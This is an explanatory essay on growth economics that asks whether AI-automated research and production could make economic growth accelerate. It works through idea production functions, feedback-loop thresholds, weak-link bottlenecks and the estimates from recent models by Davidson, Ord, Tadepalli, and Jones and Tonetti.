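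Using one value of β for both periods also creates a problem. In Kremer's more general model, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power 1 − sβ, where s is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of s. At that value, growth accelerates if β is 1, because the power is two thirds, but not if β is 3.1, because the power is slightly below zero. If land's share is only 10 percent, as in Kremer's version with capital, the power is about 0.7 even with β at 3.1, and growth still accelerates. Garfinkel similarly says that the model may no longer predict this kind of growth if one estimates a key parameter from recent data. The joint explanation is plausible, but it requires either that land played a small role or that research got harder more slowly in the past than it does now.

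Automated invention could make research effort rise with output again, as it did before 1880. People no longer have more children when output rises, but higher output can buy more computers to run AI systems that do research. Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, then to more AI systems, and then to more ideas. Research effort would respond within months or years instead of generations. Whether this loop would be strong enough to accelerate growth depends on β and on the share of research that machines can do.

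### Earlier changes in the method of invention

People have changed how they invent several times, and these episodes are the closest precedents for automated invention.

Organised science is the strongest candidate for having changed the growth trend. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. World output took about a century to double at that time, but later came to double about every 15 years too. He suggests, "though only weakly", that the new growth mode may have come from networks of specialists who share what they learn, in place of the slower spread of seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour. If so, a new method of invention grew quickly for more than a century before it had much effect on the whole economy. The match in growth rates is weak evidence, and many other things changed in the same period, including trade,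 law and the use of coal.

Invention changed again from the late nineteenth century, as German dye makers and then American companies such as General Electric set up industrial laboratories and hired teams of scientists to invent full time. American manufacturers employed about 2,800 scientists and engineers in their laboratories in 1921 and almost ten times as many in 1940. Yet productivity grew at most slightly faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s. Part of the reason must be that laboratories replaced independent inventors, so total research effort grew much less than tenfold.

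A new method can still transform a single industry. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because it gave breeders a procedure for developing varieties suited to each area. American corn yields stayed near 25 bushels an acre for about seventy years until the mid-1930s. They then began a long rise, helped by fertiliser and machinery, and now exceed 170. The trend in corn yields clearly changed, but corn was too small a part of the economy for the change to show in national growth.

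The computer came closest to automating research. It took over calculations that had occupied rooms full of clerks, and it made new kinds of research possible, from weather simulation to genome sequencing. Yet rapid advances in computing after 1945 did not produce a lasting increase in the growth of income per person. The formula for steady growth suggests why. Computers made researchers more productive at some tasks, but people still had to do the rest, so the growth of research effort remained tied to the number of people. The steady 2 percent growth is therefore good evidence about partial automation of research, but much weaker evidence about full automation, which no economy has tried.

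### Did great inventions only keep growth from slowing?

Jones raises the more pessimistic possibility that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet only kept growth from falling. If so, AI may be the latest great idea that keeps it at 2 percent for a while longer.

This is hard to test, because nobody can observe the twentieth century without electricity. American growth slowed between 1973 and 1995, then picked up for a few years as businesses put computers and the internet to use, as one would expect if growth depends on new major technologies. But oil prices, schooling and the end of the postwar boom also affected growth in those years. The figures from Bloom and his co-authors suggest that great inventions were not enough by themselves, since growth stayed level only while research effort rose 23-fold. If those figures are right, steady growth can be explained without giving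 any single invention a special role.

They do support Jones's worry about the future. The share of people who work in research cannot keep rising, and population growth is slowing. If research effort eventually grows by only 1 percent a year and β is 3.1, technology growth falls from 1.3 to about 0.3 percent a year. Almeida and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Jones, in which long-run growth in living standards drops from 2 to 0.3 percent a year.

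AI could make up for slower growth in the number of human researchers. To keep technology growing at 1.3 percent a year, effective research effort would have to grow by 4 percent a year. If the number of human researchers grew by 1 percent a year, AI would have to supply the other 3 percent by doubling each researcher's output about every 23 years. To raise growth in technology to 2.6 percent and hold it there, effective research effort would have to grow by 8 percent a year, and AI would have to double each researcher's output about every ten years, indefinitely.

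A single large improvement would not do either of these things for long. An AI system that doubled every researcher's output and then stopped improving would offset the missing growth in human researchers for about 23 years, after which technology would slow as before. Even a very large effect could be invisible on a chart of income per person, because the line would have stayed straight.

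## When would automated invention make growth accelerate?

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement predates most of the models economists now use to study it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on each machine designing its successor.

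Good's argument that each machine will design a better one needs a further premise about diminishing returns, that each machine is a skilled enough designer to make up for the greater difficulty of the next design. Without that premise, the machines could keep improving and still never pass a fixed limit. If the second machine is 50 percent better than the first, the third is 25 percent better than the second, and each later gain is half the size of the one before, no machine is ever more than 2.4 times as good as the first.

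### The threshold for acceleration

The idea production function makes this premise explicit. Suppose machines do all the research into their own software. Let C be the quantity of computing hardware and A the efficiency of the software, meaning the research work that each unit of hardware gets done. Research effort is then L = CA. Substituting this into Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β) gives

Ȧ = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate, δC^λA^(λ−β). If the hardware stays fixed, growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the machine workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining discoveries are harder, which divides it by 2^β.

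With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 41 percent with each doubling. It stays constant with β at 1, and falls by about 29 percent with each doubling with β at 1.5. A fixed number of human researchers, by contrast, could not keep growth steady with β at 1.

Let r stand for the exponent 1+λ−β. If r is above 1 and technology starts out growing at rate g₀, this model reaches a singularity after

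1/(g₀(r−1)) years.

With initial growth of 2 percent a year and r at 1.5, that is 1/(0.02 × 0.5), or 100 years. The table compares this path with steady growth.

| Years from the start | Growth rate (percent a year) | Technology (start = 1) | Technology with steady 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 90 | 20 | 100 | 5.9 |

For the first 25 years, the acceleration would be hard to tell from an ordinary run of good years or the fast phase of a long wave. The date of the singularity also depends heavily on r and the starting growth rate. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, the singularity comes after 500 years with r at 1.1 and after 50 years with r at 2. If growth starts at 20 percent, the wait is a tenth as long, which is why models of AI software, where progress is already rapid, give much earlier dates than models of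 the whole economy.

Like Roodman, Ord treats the singularity as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must come to dominate before growth reaches that point. He also points out that A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes rapid growth in the amount of machine labour but not how intelligent each machine becomes. The equation may therefore be too conservative, since machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

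### Feedback between industries

Software is only one of the things that researchers improve. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, has since worked with three economists on a model that covers several kinds of research at once. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe two feedback loops:

- In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software, so that the same chips can run still more of them.
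- In the economic loop, which Davidson's 2021 report also described, higher output pays for more research, including more computers.

Growth becomes "explosive" if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. "Explosive" here means superexponential, whether or not growth ever reaches 30 percent a year.

They set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. The last two are close to the estimates by Bloom and his co-authors. With these values, growth becomes superexponential once machines do 13 percent of the work everywhere, 17 percent of software and hardware research, or 20 percent of hardware research alone.

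A simplified version of the model shows where such low thresholds come from. Set λ to 1, and let f be the share of research tasks that machines do in a field. Suppose that when effective computing power (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) rises by 1 percent, research effort in that field rises by f percent. The field's technology can then improve by f/β percent before the extra difficulty uses up the extra effort. Improvements in software and hardware add to effective computing power, which starts another round. Growth accelerates if each round returns more than the last:

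f(software)/β(software) + f(hardware)/β(hardware) > 1

For hardware alone, the condition is f/0.2 > 1, so f must exceed 20 percent. For software and hardware together, it is f + 5f > 1, which gives a threshold of about 17 percent. Automating research on all other technology adds only about 0.5f, because β is so high there. If machines also do the same share of ordinary production, they add roughly another f by helping to produce the output that pays for more hardware. The total is then about 7.5f, and the threshold is 13 percent.

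With β at 1, the condition for software alone becomes f > 1, so even full automation would only keep growth constant. If β were 0.9, automating a little over 90 percent of software research would be enough to make growth accelerate, but if β were 1.1, no amount would be.

This also helps to explain the paper's most striking result. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. In the simplified version, software contributes 1 to the total, hardware 0.25 and everything else about 0.07. Software alone reaches the threshold of 1, so almost any contribution from elsewhere pushes the total above it. But if β for software were 1.5, software would contribute 0.67 and the total would be just under 1. The result therefore depends on full automation of software research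 and on an uncertain value of β.

The simulation's six years are also a short time for hardware to improve. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers can use better software in research almost immediately, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction first. If each round of the hardware loop takes two or three years, only two or three rounds fit into six years.

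The value of 0.2 for hardware may also be too low, because it is based on the assumption that chip researchers made all the progress in chips. If half of that progress came from discoveries in other industries, β would be 0.4. The threshold would then rise to 40 percent for hardware alone and to about 29 percent for hardware and software together. Chip designers have also relied on software for decades. If that software did research work that isn't included in the count of researchers, research effort grew faster than the figures show, and β is again too low. This would help explain why computer-aided design has not already started the loop.

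The thresholds of 17 and 20 percent mostly concern computing technology. In the simplified version, chips and software could improve ever faster while income per person stayed on its old trend, because people would still do the rest of the research and production. Computing also diverged from the rest of the economy after 1945. Only the 13 percent threshold, where machines work throughout the economy, directly concerns a break in the growth trend.

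### Machines that build machines

Most discussion of self-improving AI is about research, but automating ordinary production might do more for growth. That is the main finding of Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, revised in 2025. (Korinek is also an author of the paper on feedback loops.)

Today a firm that buys more machines soon runs short of people to operate them, so adding capital alone cannot keep the economy growing. If machines could do every kind of work, that limit would disappear, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines. Suppose each machine produces output worth 0.3 of a new machine a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and 5 percent of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines and total output then grow by 10 percent a year (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.05), even if technology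 never improves. If the machines also keep getting better at building machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

Land and natural resources could stop growth from accelerating indefinitely, because nobody can make more land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to land and natural resources below 5 percent. At 5 percent, growth would settle at 20 times the growth rate of total factor productivity, compared with about 1.5 times today. If total factor productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year, the economy would grow by 26 percent a year instead of 2 percent, a large break from the historical trend without any change in the pace of invention.

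Automating research while people still do the production has a much smaller long-run effect in the same framework. Bloom and his co-authors' estimate for the whole economy implies that λ/β is about one third, well below the level at which growth would accelerate. Long-run growth in technology is a third of population growth if people do the research and half if machines do it. With population growing by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent, which is also a trend break but not an explosion.

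There could still be a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The boom might also help engineers build machines that can do all production, in which case the temporary acceleration would lead to a permanent one.

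If machines take part in both research and production, the two effects multiply each other. Let α be the exponent on capital in the production of goods and ξ the exponent on capital in research. Both rise as machines take over more tasks. Growth accelerates if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

With α at one third and β at 3.1, ξ would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. That is impossible if λ is at most 1, because even fully automating research only raises ξ to λ. But with α at 0.9, ξ only has to exceed 0.31. If most production were automated, partly automating research could therefore be enough, even if research gets harder as quickly as Bloom and his co-authors estimate.

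These calculations assume that machine research would have the same λ and β as human research. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why it might do better. Human brains can communicate only slowly, while a large computer system can work as a single unit, so extra machine research might involve less duplication. Large systems might also combine more existing ideas at once than a person can keep in mind. And a laboratory can copy its best AI researcher, whereas hiring more people tends to lower their average quality. Ekerdt and Wu, who allowed for this fall in quality, put λ/β for human research at about three fifths instead of one third, which is still below 1.

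Other theories of growth are less favourable to acceleration. If some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, research may have a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. Automation would then raise growth only until research reached that speed. The data Bloom and his co-authors used cannot rule out such a limit, because the data determine only the ratio λ/β, and both λ and β could be close to zero. Profits could also limit growth. Firms invest in research because they expect to stay ahead of their rivals for a while, and few would pay for new inventions if each was displaced within weeks.

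Automation could even slow the growth of knowledge. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms make discoveries by combining existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. AI makes combinations easier, but it also changes how firms compete, and in one simulation they combine ideas that are closer together. Beyond a certain level of automation, the loss from less ambitious research outweighs the gain from more research, and knowledge grows more slowly. This is a numerical example, not an estimate, but it shows that more research need not mean faster progress if automation also changes what researchers study.

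### Acceleration without a singularity

In the loop with exponent r, growth that keeps accelerating always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation and is not true of superexponential growth in general. His simplest counterexample is

Ȧ = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as technology advances, but A is finite at every date.

The difference shows in the doubling times. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, even infinitely many doublings take only about 34 years in total. With A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

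This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly as A grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ray Kurzweil, though associated with the word "singularity", preferred an equation of this form because it avoids infinite quantities. But the case is narrow, because a slightly stronger effect would produce a singularity and modest diminishing returns can stop the acceleration altogether.

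Ord's more important argument is about delay. AI systems improve one version at a time, and people or machines must design, train and deploy each version before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are.

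A singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. The size of each improvement hardly matters. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, A becomes infinite in finite time even when every generation adds only the same small amount. If every generation takes a year, A is still finite at any given date, even if it is squared each time.

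In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop that would meet this condition. If AI took over the research that doubles computer speed every two years, the AI researchers would themselves run twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computer speed would become infinite after four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, which is how long Chan and colleagues say a large training run can take today. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, and after that there are four doublings a year. Speed then multiplies by 16 every year, but the growth rate no longer rises.

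Ord finds it plausible that AI progress will follow roughly this course. Growth starts at the steady rate of human research, speeds up as machines shorten the loop, steadies at a much higher rate when the loop cannot get any shorter, and slows as the technology approaches its limits. His estimates of today's generation times range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, through months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of making chips. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also advance.

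This makes forecasting harder. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is superexponential, but it need not lead to a singularity. Some measures can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, if a system stops making errors on one kind of task, its average time between errors on that task becomes infinite, though it might still be poor at everything else.

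A lasting rise in the growth rate from 2 to 10 percent would break the historical trend even if growth then stopped accelerating and never reached a singularity. Singularity dates, such as the six years in the feedback model, are therefore better read as rough guides to when growth would become very fast.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

The equation L = CA treats all research work as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that it would then always be possible to replace a brilliant AI researcher with enough first-year students. His own model therefore separates the share of tasks that AI can do (capability) from the work it gets done with given hardware (efficiency). Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough:

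- Efficiency: λη/β > 1, where η is the percentage rise in efficiency when technology improves by 1 percent.
- Capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1, where μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when technology improves by 1 percent. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others.

If efficiency improves but capability does not, people become the limit. If only people can do 10 percent of the tasks, and research needs all tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), even unlimited AI can raise research effort only to ten times what the human researchers could do alone. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370 times. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for AI research. Tadepalli takes the 0.61 from a model of the economy-wide effects of automation.

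If capability improves but efficiency does not, hardware becomes the limit, because learning new tasks only spreads the same computing power over more of them.

Tadepalli then estimates both conditions from recent data. The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories, his measure of research effort, have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so the efficiency condition is only just met. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

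Capability is harder to measure, because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones machines can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023, the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines this trend with the lengths of 96 test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He puts the capability ratio at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, after removing the part of the trend due to greater computing power.

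That estimate assumes the difficulty of automating a research task depends on its length. Choosing a good question may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. METR's estimates also go up to only about 16 hours, so estimates for very long tasks require extrapolation.

Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His conclusion that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80 percent of the simulations. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

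### How fast, and how certain?

The efficiency ratio plays the same role as λ/β in the simple loop, and growth accelerates only if the ratio is above 1. Tadepalli compares his figure with earlier estimates by Erdil and co-authors, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
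| Tadepalli | AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. An estimate for a single field also doesn't account for gains from better hardware or from discoveries elsewhere, unless the researchers removed those effects.

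Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central values, between 1.2 and 1.9 across three fields of AI, to estimate how fast an intelligence explosion might be. They conclude that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of the full automation of AI research, if the ratio stayed at this level and no other bottleneck appeared. They name four possible obstacles: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Davidson and Korinek are among the paper's authors, along with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so its agreement with the model of feedback loops is not independent support for that model.

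The time needed for a large acceleration depends heavily on how fast research proceeds just after automation. If λ is 1 and efficiency at first grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, progress in the simple loop becomes ten times as fast in about two years with a ratio of 1.9 and about six years with a ratio of 1.2. But if full automation immediately triples the pace of progress, the time with a ratio of 1.2 falls to about one and a half years. Such a jump is possible, since Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Whether those millions could work together productively depends on λ.

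Researchers infer λ/β from at least rough measurements of how fast AI efficiency, transistor density and the number of researchers have grown. They usually cannot measure λ and β separately, but the predicted speed depends on both values, not just their ratio. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, a technology that starts out growing at 2 percent a year reaches its singularity in 100 years. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the ratio is the same but the singularity takes 200 years.

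Most of these calculations assume full automation, and also that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the research it can do. Cunningham and colleagues treat the second assumption separately. They multiply the return to research (λ/β in the simple loop) by how much AI's capabilities improve when its algorithms become more efficient, and by how much research effort rises when those capabilities improve. The product must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The simple loop in effect sets both extra terms to 1. If a 10 percent gain in efficiency raised research effort by only 5 percent, the return to research would have to be above 2, which is higher than every central value in the table.

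## What could keep growth close to its old rate?

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but, as Jones observes, nobody is 100 million times as productive. Most work also depends on things that have improved far less than computers. A weak link is a slowly improving task that output depends on, so it limits the gain from improving other tasks. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold, although nearly everything else worked.

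Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Spending shifts to tasks that machines have not improved, such as nursing, which increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it explains how an economy could automate more tasks every year and still grow at a steady rate. But as Jones and Tonetti note, growth in this model can explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

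### What is it worth to make some tasks free?

The size of the effect depends on σ, the measure of how easily tasks can replace one another, applied here to the whole economy instead of research alone. Let F be the output of the tasks that machines are about to make free, R the output of all other tasks, and Y total output. In the standard model,

Y^(−p) = aF^(−p) + bR^(−p), where p = (1−σ)/σ

and a and b are constants. In competitive markets, the first term's share of the right-hand side equals the share of total costs that goes to the F tasks. Call this share s. The second term is then (1−s)Y^(−p).

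Now let F become unlimited. Because σ is below 1, p is positive and the first term falls to zero. Only the second term is left, so the new level of output satisfies

Y(new)^(−p) = (1−s)Y^(−p)

which gives

Y(new)/Y = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Cost share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (roughly all software) | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
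| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 10 | 1,000 |

The labels for software and cognitive work use Jones and Tonetti's estimates. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also cites the 19 percent gain from making half of all inputs free as one reason to expect little from AI for some time.

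That figure is a poor guide to the long run, because the formula holds the output of the other tasks constant, as if the people who used to do the newly free tasks stopped working. If they move to the remaining tasks instead and are equally productive there, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s). With s at 50 percent and σ at 0.2, output becomes 2.4 times as large instead of 1.19 times. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the smaller figure applies better at first and the larger one later.

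Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who reviewed a dozen arguments about fast growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include this movement of workers in their example. They leave a tenth of tasks to people and set σ at 0.5. Output then rises 100-fold, with a factor of 10 from the formula and another 10 from moving everyone to the remaining tasks. This would be a level shift, but if it took 17 or 18 years, the economy would grow by about 30 percent a year during that time, which is their threshold for explosive growth.

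Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1. As their price collapsed, the share of business income paid for them fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. That share would have risen if computing could easily replace other inputs. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour also find values below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that σ for individual tasks must be lower still, because these estimates also include the effect of firms automating more tasks in response to prices.

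This is one of the main changes since Erdil and Besiroglu's review, which used a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and considered values below about a third, which could block massive increases in output, probably implausible. Jones and Tonetti's main value in March 2026 was 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives it as 0.2 in a later version. All of these estimates rely on ordinary changes in prices and wages, and nobody has observed what happens when a third of all work becomes almost free.

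### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several American industries and in the private business sector as a whole, and to judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

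The method then splits growth in total factor productivity into a baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources, and the amount by which machines improve faster than people, multiplied by capital's share of income. For private business since 1950, the baseline was at most about −0.1 percent a year, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points faster than people, and capital's share averaged 35 percent. The total is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year.

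They next asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. In the draft of 29 March 2026, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 disappears, so growth depended more on giving machines new tasks than on making them better at old ones. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 become so cheap that they account for almost no spending, and further improvement adds next to nothing.

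The exact percentage is not very reliable. A January draft put the loss at "essentially all" of the growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributes about half of past growth to automation, perhaps using a different definition. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the March figure falls to 57 percent. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the calculation shows little.

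### The projected delay

Jones and Tonetti built a model of the future in which better technology leads to more automation of production and research, which in turn improves technology. In their slow case, machines improve and spread as they have in American business since 1950. In their fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

Growth accelerates in both cases, but slowly. In the slow case of the March draft, income per person is only 13 percent above its old trend in 2060, and growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The corresponding gain in income was 19 percent in January and is 15 percent in the latest figures, from slides that Jones presented on 1 May 2026. In the fast case, growth rises to 13 percent a year in the slides, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. In the March draft's fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless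 people must always do some essential tasks. Growth in the slides' fast case starts at 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the actual American rate, so the fast case's dates are probably too early even if computers are the right model for everything else.

The slow case is less reassuring than it looks. Its growth rate eventually settles at

Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly the economy feeds back into its own improvement. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the result is 19 percent a year. It takes a very long time to get there, but it would be an enormous trend break. The rate would be 9 percent with Φ at 0.9 and 49 percent with Φ at 0.98, and above 1 growth explodes. Errors this small in Φ are well within the uncertainty about σ and past automation.

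If machines eventually learn every task, weak links therefore delay acceleration but don't prevent it. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth rises for a while and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the slow case, nobody could use GDP to distinguish these two futures for the next 75 years.

### Does past automation describe general AI?

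Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set bottlenecks aside when they calculated that growth could start to accelerate with as little as 13 percent of work automated. Their result can hold in an economy with weak links only if automation is fast enough to overcome them, and Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how fast that is. If capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly

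x/(1−σ)

plus a small amount for other improvements. Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The reason is that people crowd into the tasks that are left. If machines take over half of those tasks, twice as many people are available for each of the others.

With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, automation adds about 2.4 percentage points to growth each year, close to what has happened. To add 30 points, x would have to be 21 percent, so the set of tasks done by humans would halve about every three years instead of every 40. Even with σ at zero, where weak links limit growth the most, an x of 30 percent would be enough. Fast enough automation therefore overcomes bottlenecks, as long as there are tasks left to automate and enough machines to do them.

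Automation fast enough to break the historical growth trend would be unprecedented. Even the fastest industries in Jones and Tonetti's data, computers and software, automated only about 3 to 4 percent of their remaining tasks a year. Bayesian Investor replies that those rates reflect machines built for a single purpose, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and the economy to be growing at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

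That argument depends mostly on the forecast for robots, which is its weakest part. The forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones. Jones expects people to keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Driving was also expected to be automated soon, but more than 20 years have passed since driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005. General-purpose software could speed up progress over the next 20 years, but impressive test results on cognitive work are only indirect evidence of how well robots will do wiring and nursing.

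Coey (2026) criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model on other grounds in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks at once, but firms have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them. And it fixes the difficulty of research at its historical value, although AI might make old results easier to find and combine. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Aiming research at bottlenecks seems the most important change, because it would raise x where weak links hold output back most.

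The two sides mostly agree on the mechanism, but they disagree about whether the set of tasks only people can do will shrink at roughly the old rate of 2 percent a year or about ten times as fast, and about whether those tasks will ever run out.

### Experiments, hardware and crowded research

Research has weak links of its own, and these could hold back growth even if AI systems were better scientists than any person.

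One limit is the time that physical experiments take. Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of testing. AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to eight years, so research would go only 1.25 times as fast. To go faster, researchers would need quicker tests, such as simulations accurate enough to replace some of the laboratory work. Slow experiments therefore delay acceleration, but they would prevent it only if the time needed for each experiment could not keep falling. In that case, research would reach a higher speed and stay there, as Ord expects when each cycle of a feedback loop has a minimum length.

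The supply of computing hardware could also limit growth, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments too. Under the weak-link formula, if thinking and experiments each make up half the cost of research and σ is 0.2, unlimited free thinking increases effective research by only 19 percent. Spending the entire budget on experiments would bring the total increase to 138 percent. After that, research effort can grow only as fast as the supply of experimental hardware. For software research alone, this limit could stop a runaway loop.

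Hardware is easier to expand than the number of human scientists, though. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, and that enough computing power to do one person's work would cost around $15,000. In their simplest model, which assumes no technical progress, this is just cheap enough for growth of 30 percent a year if people save a fifth of their income. If matching a human brain took ten times as much computation, which is at the high end of the estimates they used, the cost would be far too high. But hardware prices were then halving every two and a half years, and if that continued, the higher cost would delay such growth by about eight years.

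A newer objection is that research may not speed up much when far more researchers work at once. The idea production function allows for some duplication, but it also implies that every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage, so with enough researchers there would be no limit to how fast progress could go. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, usually several times over.

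Trammell's proposal is that there is a limit at any moment to how many researchers can be useful, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit over time. He gives Anthropic's development of teams of AI agents as an example of such a tool. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it never matters, and the usual condition for an explosion applies.
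- If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough for progress to keep speeding up, there is an explosion later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but cannot make it keep rising.

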